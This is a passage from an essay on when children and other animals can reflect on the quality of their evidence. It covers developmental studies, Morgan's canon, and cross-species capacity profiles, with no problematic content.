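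The evidence on three-year-olds is less clear. They did not distinguish good reasons from bad in the German study, and in the experiment with lenses that also tested apes, they did not look again more often after conflicting views. But in *Epistemology for Beginners*, when three-year-olds heard that a puppet was mistaken about which box held something, they correctly chose the other box, whether the puppet had stated her belief herself or the experimenter had reported it. On standard false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone can act on a belief that is no longer true, only 22 per cent of their answers were correct.

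With two boxes, a child who hears "she is mistaken" can work out where to look, so the statement works as an overriding defeater. The experiment therefore does not show that three-year-olds can judge a source to be poor evidence, but it suggests that children can use the idea of getting something wrong before they can pass the usual tests for understanding belief. This supports Melis and Blakey's proposal that a child could have a partial grasp of evidence at that stage, and it poses a problem for Davidson's view that people acquire the ideas of error and belief together.

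In November 2025, Emily Sanford's team was giving the chimpanzee tests to two- to four-year-olds, according to SciTechDaily's *Psychologists Discover That Chimps Can Think Rationally, Like Humans* (2025). Sanford, one of the chimpanzee researchers, said people often associate the apes' flexible reasoning with four-year-olds. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the conference abstract from June 2026, gives results only for chimpanzees.

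If two-year-olds switched boxes after the stone but not after the leaf, we could not tell, as with the apes, whether they were judging the rattle as evidence or just identifying the stone. It would be more informative if children failed at two but succeeded at four, particularly if the younger children could already connect the stone with the noise, because they would then be failing for some reason other than not knowing what had rattled.

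### Saying how one knows

In 1991 Daniela O'Neill and Alison Gopnik asked children how they had learned what a hidden object was, for example by seeing it, feeling it or being told. Older children did better than three-year-olds, who often knew what the object was but had trouble saying how they had found out. These three-year-olds had formed a belief from good evidence but couldn't identify that evidence when asked.

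Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) found that children learn to justify "I know" before they learn to justify "I don't know". They hid objects and asked children aged three to seven to justify correct claims about whether they knew what was there. Children under five gave a good justification for knowing only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for those aged five to seven. Children under six gave a good justification for not knowing 21 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for those aged six and seven. Not knowing is harder to justify because a child has to notice that she lacked something she would have needed, whereas she can justify knowing by recalling what she saw.

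Lucas Butler and colleagues (2020) studied which informants children chose and how the same children explained their choices. Children aged three to seven tended to pick a generally reliable informant over an unreliable one. Four- and five-year-olds also preferred an informant who had checked the facts on a particular occasion to one who hadn't, regardless of general reliability, but six- and seven-year-olds gave more relevant explanations for that choice. An association between a person and right answers cannot explain the preference for someone who checked, because it would favour whoever had usually been right. The children may have relied on a rule such as "people who look get it right", but even that rule is about what makes a source good.

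Explanations keep improving for several years. In a 2021 study, Kirsten Blakey and colleagues let children aged three to eight select the information they needed for a task and then asked how they had chosen it. Melis and Blakey give these approximate figures:

| Age | Gave a relevant explanation | Gave a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15% |
| 6 | 60% | 30% |
| 7 | 75–80% | 50% |

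More than 90 per cent of eight-year-olds gave a relevant explanation. Many five-year-olds, then, understood what kind of answer to give, but few gave the right one.

*When children can explain why they believe a claim* also finds that children give more plausible reasons for their beliefs as they get older. It cites evidence that this ability develops independently of the ability to evaluate evidence, but the two can affect each other. As the paper's full title says, children who can explain why they believe a claim suggest a better way to test it. Being able to state a reason may help a child see what would count against it.

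### Arguing with a partner

Direct questions may make children seem less able than they are. A child who cannot answer when an experimenter asks "how do you know?" may still mention her evidence when a partner is about to look in the wrong place. In an experiment in *Preschool children use meta-talk to make rational collaborative decisions* (2022), 64 children aged three and five searched for a toy with an adult who kept suggesting the wrong place. The children objected by reporting what they had seen, saying things like "I saw it move".

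Köymen and Tomasello (2018), in *Children's meta-talk in their collaborative decision making with peers*, studied 98 five-year-olds and 98 seven-year-olds in pairs that had to settle a disagreement without an adult's help. Each child in a pair watched a different film about an imaginary animal called a selk, and the pair then chose three things for its home. In the most important condition, for example, one child had heard from a selk that selks eat rocks, while the other had heard from a girl, Lisa, that they eat sand. Lisa said that somebody had told her this and that she wasn't sure.

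Both age groups mostly chose what the selk had recommended. The reported statistics imply an average of about 2.5 out of three items for the five-year-olds and 2.4 for the seven-year-olds, compared with 1.5 for guessing. The older children chose no better, but they talked about the evidence more. Ten pairs of seven-year-olds and four pairs of five-year-olds discussed how reliable the information was or who it had come from, with remarks such as "she said she was not sure".

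Most of the five-year-olds therefore reached the better-supported answer without discussing why it was better. They may have compared the sources silently, or the child who had heard Lisa may have felt less sure and given way. Another condition supports the second, simpler explanation. When both children had heard an unsure Lisa, they were less likely to voice and justify disagreements than when both had heard a selk. If weaker evidence makes a child less insistent, a pair can settle on the better answer without either child comparing the evidence.

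In a second study with 120 children, a puppet disagreed with the child and asked about the child's source. Five-year-olds were more likely to change their minds if their own information was unreliable, but three-year-olds were not, even though the puppet had asked about their source. This fits Heyes and colleagues' view that children learn from others how to interpret their own uncertainty, provided we add that not every prompt can teach them this at every age.

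### Whether doing or saying marks reflection

Korsgaard's two marks of reflection are identifying a piece of evidence and assessing it, and a child could do both silently. If we counted only children who can explain themselves, we would have to say that Butler's four-year-olds did not assess whether an informant had checked, even though they chose on that basis. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count every child who gives a reason. A child may simply have learned to say "Because I saw it" when someone objects, and the adults in the photograph experiment gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made.

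Neither a sensible choice nor a sensible explanation is enough by itself to show that a child is reflecting on reasons. A better sign is that the child's trust changes with the quality of the evidence when everything else stays the same. By that standard, the evidence of reflection is weak at two, mixed at three and good at four, when children discount "I've seen it" from someone who could not see clearly. Four is earlier than the traditional age of reason. The studies show that children can assess reasons before they can explain them well, but they don't show that children could do so without language, since four-year-olds have been talking for years.

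A reflectivist might accept this but say that a child must be able to assess her own beliefs. The children who gave up a belief after learning that their reason for it was bad were also four or five, and they came close to doing this, but another person had identified the reason for them. McDowell's obligation to reflect on one's beliefs requires being able to ask for oneself whether one's reasons are good, and the studies of explanation are better evidence of when children can do that.

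### A climb, a step or several changes

Children seek help when unsure before age two, prefer accurate speakers by three, respond to reasons about reasons at four and justify their own ignorance at about six. Their explanations of how they chose their information are still improving at eight. These ages suggest that several abilities develop separately, rather than through a single change in kind at four or six, which we might expect to produce them all at about the same time.

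But the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in what they measure. A child might acquire one general ability at four and need more memory or vocabulary to use it in the harder tasks. Butler's study reduces this problem because the children explained their own choices. Even in that study, the ability to explain appeared at a later age than the ability to choose.

The gradual rise in the averages across age groups could also hide sudden changes in individual children. Suppose every child switched overnight from never giving a relevant explanation to always giving one, half of them by age five and nearly all by age eight. The group's average would still rise smoothly, much as it did in Blakey's 2021 study.

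If each child's abilities improved steadily, it would be hard to say when the transformation into a new kind of mind began. If many abilities changed together, reflectivists could reasonably suspect a common cause, though that cause might be better memory or language rather than a new form of mind. If the abilities developed at different times, reflectivists would have to say which one matters. If they chose the ability to state one's reasons, they would face a further problem, because children can explain why they know something before they can explain why they don't.

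Boyle could reply that the transformation is a change in the kind of capacity a child exercises, and that it need not produce any particular pattern of test scores. That reply would protect his view from these results, but he could then no longer cite the age of reason as support.

To tell the patterns apart, researchers would have to follow the same children from age two to eight. Every few months, they could give each child the stone test, a test with an adviser who can or cannot see clearly, and questions about how she knows things. If the abilities usually appeared within weeks of one another in each child, whatever her age, the case for a single change would be much stronger. If a child passed the first two tests years before she could answer the questions, her ability to assess evidence could not have depended on being able to state her reasons.

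## How to compare rationality across species

Researchers can watch an ability develop in a child who fails a test at three by giving the test again at five. They have no such record of how human thinking evolved, so they must compare living species. These species differ in their senses, upbringing and motives as well as in how they think, so it is easy to mistake some other difference for a difference in rationality.

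### Degree and kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined an ape giving a fair account of its own abilities. The ape would say it could plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with stones, but would admit that it had never thought of making a stone into a tool. Darwin called the gap between human and animal minds immense, yet "one of degree and not of kind". He argued that memory, curiosity, reason and the emotions exist in other animals, at least in an early form.

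In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin accepted that self-consciousness and abstract thought might be unique to humans. If so, he suspected they were by-products of other advanced abilities, which came mainly from the long use of language. He also asked at what age an infant starts to reflect on its own existence, and answered that we cannot say, nor can we say where on the scale of living things such reflection begins.

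A capacity can evolve in small steps and still be entirely absent in other species. Birds' wings evolved gradually from forelimbs, but crocodiles, their closest living relatives, cannot fly. So even if reflection evolved gradually, chimpanzees may have none of it. A species can also have a unique ability without having a different kind of mind. Bats find insects by listening for echoes, but the rest of their thinking may be much like that of other mammals. Someone who claims that reflection makes human minds different in kind has to show that it changes much else about them, as transformative theories say.

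In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) accept that humans evolved gradually but argue that human minds work in a fundamentally different way from those of other animals. Many animals can learn relations they perceive, such as whether two things look alike, but according to Penn and colleagues, only humans reason about relations between relations. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

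One of their main examples is an experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues (2001) with two baboons and two people. Each participant saw a set of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and had to choose another set with the same relation among its icons. Both species learned this and could do it with new icons. The researchers then cut the first set to two icons. This hardly affected the people. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when the icons were different.

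The baboons may have been comparing how varied the sets were. A standard measure of variety is entropy, which for a set of icons that are all different is the base-2 logarithm of the number of icons.

| Set of icons | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 |
| 2 identical icons | 0 |
| 16 different icons | log₂ 16 = 4 |
| 2 different icons | log₂ 2 = 1 |

A baboon that had learned to match high variety with high variety would find two different icons confusing, but not two identical ones, because the entropy of two different icons is closer to that of identical icons than to that of 16 different ones. Most people, by contrast, treat any difference as "different".

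This study tested only two baboons, and variety cannot explain everything baboons do. Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair (2001) found that baboons could learn to treat two objects as the same if they had a similar history with both, such as having eaten them. Penn and colleagues consider this a sophisticated learned rule, but not a grasp of sameness as an abstract relation.

If Penn and colleagues are right, it matters for reflection on reasons, because to think of a stone as weakening the support that a rattle gives to a belief, an animal would have to think about how one thing affects the relation between two others. They would presumably say that a chimpanzee that leaves the box has only worked out which object made the noise. The stone test fits both their view and the view that chimpanzees assess evidence. In 2008 they wrote of "compelling evidence of an absence" of higher-order reasoning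 in animals. That claim was too strong where the assessment of evidence is concerned, because researchers had barely begun to test it.

Several replies appeared in the same journal issue. According to *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), human minds seem cut off from those of other animals because all our closest relatives have died out. This explains how a wide gap could exist without a sudden leap, but it does not narrow the gap between living humans and chimpanzees. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that prepare children to do so, although nobody yet knows what those experiences are. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether the discontinuity comes from external systems of symbols. Penn and colleagues think that language or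 culture alone cannot explain it.

They also describe the discontinuity as a difference in the *degree* to which humans and animals approximate a system that manipulates symbols. Calling a difference one of "degree" or "kind" is therefore less informative than it seems. It is more useful to name a particular ability and ask which species have it.

### Choosing between explanations

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Psychologists now call this rule Morgan's canon. Morgan had a dog that learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and eventually learned to do it regularly. Under the canon, we should not say that the dog understood latches if this learning explains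 what it did.

Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* shows that people have used the canon in very different ways. Some behaviourists took it to forbid all explanations in terms of thoughts and feelings. Many psychologists now take it to mean that we should accept the least sophisticated explanation that fits, while others take it to mean only that we shouldn't accept a more sophisticated one until we have ruled out simpler ones.

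Fitzpatrick objects that underestimating animals is as much a mistake as overestimating them. When Karl von Frisch studied how honeybees tell one another where food is, he could have explained their behaviour by saying that they followed the scent of returning bees. If he had accepted this explanation because it was simpler, he might never have discovered their dance language.

Simplicity does not justify Morgan's canon. Morgan himself thought that the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was often the one we would give for a person's. It may also be simpler to suppose that humans and chimpanzees inherited one mechanism from a common ancestor than that each evolved its own. A better defence of the canon is that basic forms of learning are common in nature and sophisticated ones are probably rare. Fitzpatrick agrees that this kind of background knowledge can matter, since a fruit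 fly's brain is probably too small to support metacognition. But the same reasoning gives much weaker grounds for doubting that an ape is capable of it.

Fitzpatrick's alternative, which he calls Evidentialism, is that the evidence must favour an explanation over its rivals. Niederl and Virányi apply this rule to dogs and chimpanzees.

Success on a test may not show that an animal reflects on its evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose chimpanzees would switch boxes 80 per cent of the time if they judged the rattle to be poor evidence, and just as often if they had merely identified the stone as the thing that rattled. Seeing them switch then gives no reason to prefer either explanation. If another test produced switching 80 per cent of the time on the first explanation and 20 per cent on the second, a switch would favour the first by 4 to 1.

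Fitzpatrick also counts background knowledge as evidence. If humans inherited the ability to reflect, chimpanzees' closer relation to us is a reason to think them more likely than dogs to have it. That relation is much weaker evidence if people acquire the ability mainly from one another, as Heyes and colleagues think they acquire explicit metacognition.

### Comparing animals with real people

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against a different error, which he calls "anthropofabulation". It means setting the standard for a mental ability at human level while exaggerating how well humans do. He takes his remedy from David Hume, who thought that if humans and animals share a mental operation, we should explain it the same way for both. If we doubt that a dog's success shows real understanding, we should be equally willing to doubt that a person's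 success does.

Buckner bases his warning partly on adults' errors about their own reasons. He also cites an analysis of dozens of studies in which people tended to explain their own behaviour by their beliefs and desires, but other people's behaviour by things like background and circumstances. People may do the same when they compare themselves with animals.

Tests that compare humans with other animals can be unfair. As Buckner reports, the primatologist Christophe Boesch found that experiments on understanding other minds often compared captive chimpanzees with free-living humans. The humans dealt with members of their own species, while the chimpanzees dealt with humans. Children sometimes had a parent nearby or used familiar materials, and the apes did not.

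Some adults in the tablet experiment failed to prefer the reliable informant, which shows why adults should take the same tests. If only dogs had taken the test and failed, their failure might have looked like evidence that dogs cannot judge a source.

Buckner's warning has less force against reflectivists who require only the ability to reflect. One careful assessment of a witness's testimony is enough to show that a juror has this ability, even if she forms most of her beliefs without using it. Reflectivists exaggerate if they suppose that people usually believe things because they have assessed their reasons, but not if they claim only that people can assess them. Reflectivists who make this weaker claim should also judge animals by their best performances.

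### Comparing mistakes

A behaviour can have several possible causes, so success on a test seldom shows how an animal succeeded. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, recommend looking instead for signatures, which are characteristic errors, biases and other patterns in how a species processes information. In Fagot's experiment, for example, baboons and people both succeeded with 16 icons and differed only when the set shrank to two.

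Experiments with cups show the same advantage. Chimpanzees tested by Engelmann and colleagues seemed to reason logically with two cups, and the researchers had reason to doubt this only because the chimpanzees had difficulty with three and four.

*Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* also favours studying errors and limits. It argues that a powerful form of associative learning could explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning. More tests of the same type, designed only to exclude association, would therefore not help much.

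Two different processes can also produce the same errors. Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts that signature testing can overcome the strongest version of this problem. That seems right, but a serious rival explanation has to match a whole pattern of successes and failures, which is harder than matching one success.

To compare reflection, researchers could vary how well a revealed object explains a noise. A stone might explain a loud rattle fully, a bean only partly and a leaf not at all. Human adults and chimpanzees could then choose between the rattling box and a box with another clue. If both became less confident by similar amounts and made similar mistakes with the bean, it would be more plausible that they were thinking in similar ways. An animal that considered only whether the object had made the noise might treat the bean exactly like the stone or the leaf.

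### Profiles instead of a ranking

The table below compares seven groups on five capacities. "Shown" means that experiments favour the claim that the group has the capacity over the main rival explanations. "Disputed" means that experiments suggest the group has it, but a simpler explanation fits about as well. "Not shown" means that the group failed the tests or has not been suitably tested. Monitoring uncertainty here means being sensitive to how sure one is, whether or not one also thinks about one's own thoughts.

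| Capacity | Adults | Five-year-olds | Two-year-olds | Chimpanzees | Monkeys | Dogs | Rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising by strength of evidence | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Monitoring uncertainty | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Disputed | Disputed |
| Discounting defeated evidence | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Disputed | Not shown | Disputed | Not shown |
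| Stating reasons | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Judging others' reasons | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Disputed | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Some of these marks hide large differences. Five-year-olds can state reasons but often give the wrong ones. "Monkeys" includes both macaques, which do well on tests of uncertainty, and capuchins, which do less well. The vervets that learned to disregard one caller get no credit for discounting defeated evidence, because even Melis and Monsó accept that those monkeys do not meet their standard.

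Adding up the marks would not give a sound ranking, because the order depends on how much weight each ability gets, and the experiments don't determine that. With two points for "shown" and one for "disputed", monkeys and dogs would tie at two points each. Monkeys would lead by 4 to 3 if monitoring uncertainty counted double, but dogs would lead by 3 to 2 if discounting defeated evidence did instead. The points would also be misleading because they would treat disputed evidence for an ability as half an ability.

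Two-year-olds and monkeys have the same marks in every row of the table, but this doesn't show that they think equally well. The table leaves out most of what either can do, and researchers have yet to publish results for either on the tests that chimpanzees took with strong and weak clues. Every row is also something that human adults do, so they are bound to do best.

We also can't assume that an animal good at one of these things will be good at the others. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes a review of 40 years of research. The review argues that mental skills may not cluster in other species as they do in humans. A profile can show that a species monitors its uncertainty well but judges sources badly, which a single score would hide.

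Some animals may fail a test mainly because it doesn't suit their species. *Bringing big team science to comparative cognition* (2025) recommends adapting tasks to each species' senses and habits. A 15-minute wait between trials might suit fish in an aquarium but not a monkey in a testing box. A dog that can smell food has little reason to use a rattle as a clue. A fair test for dogs might have to use scents as clues, even though this would make the comparison with chimpanzees less direct.

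### Who plays the ultimatum game rationally

Even when we know what two species do, the standard we choose can decide which looks more rational. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often turn down offers they consider unfair. Keith Jensen and colleagues (2007) found that chimpanzees accepted any offer that gave them something, and called them "rational maximisers". Melis and Monsó discuss this as an example of economic rationality.

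Suppose the proposer offers two raisins and keeps eight. If only raisins matter, a chimpanzee that accepts is rational and a person who refuses is not, because two raisins are better than none. But the person may also care about fairness. Suppose she values an outcome at her own share minus *k* times the amount by which the other player's share exceeds hers. Accepting is then worth 2 − 6*k* to her and refusing is worth 0, so she maximises her utility by refusing if *k* is more than 1/3. In that case the chimpanzee and the person are both economically rational, even though they want different things.

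To say that one of them chose better, we need a view about what is worth wanting. Melis and Monsó point out that economic rationality does not provide one. Someone who thinks we should stand up to unfairness even when we lose something by it will prefer the person's choice, while someone who thinks it foolish to give up food out of resentment will prefer the chimpanzee's.

Accepting or refusing an offer doesn't show whether the player reflected. A person might refuse in anger and think of fairness only when asked to explain why. A chimpanzee might accept because it sees food and wants it. To find out whether either had assessed its reasons, an experimenter would need to change those reasons and see how the player responded.

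### Responsibility and moral consideration

If only humans can assess their reasons, they may be the only animals responsible for what they believe and do. We can blame a juror who ignores clear signs that a witness is lying, because she could have taken them into account. We don't blame a dog for trusting a man who points to an empty bowl. Responsibility can also grow gradually. We expect more of a five-year-old than of a toddler, and more still of an adult.

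Evidence that chimpanzees can discount a misleading rattle would not show that they are to blame when they fail to. To be blameworthy, a chimpanzee would plausibly also need to understand that it *ought* to have been more careful. Darwin thought that the moral sense was perhaps the "best and highest distinction" between humans and other animals, although he traced its origins to social instincts that other animals share.

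Being responsible is different from being owed moral consideration. A newborn baby cannot assess reasons, but it is still wrong to hurt her. Korsgaard denies that other animals reflect on their reasons, and she thinks only beings that reflect can have duties. But in *Fellow Creatures*, she argues that we have duties to other animals. She reasons that when we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing, we do so as creatures for whom life can go well or badly, and other animals are such creatures too.

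Other facts about an animal's mind can matter a great deal to how we should treat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a 2013 petition to a New York court on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee living alone in a dark shed. His lawyers argued that solitary confinement harms chimpanzees because of their mental abilities. Tommy could be lonely or distressed whether or not he could judge the quality of his evidence.

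Decisions about animal welfare may also call for a different standard of proof. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that, when a policy is at stake, scientists should consider how bad each possible mistake would be. If there is a one in five chance that isolation causes an animal severe suffering, and company would cost little, we have good reason to provide company without waiting to be sure. We can still follow Fitzpatrick's rule and suspend judgement about what is going on in the animal's mind, but we have to decide how to house it in the meantime.
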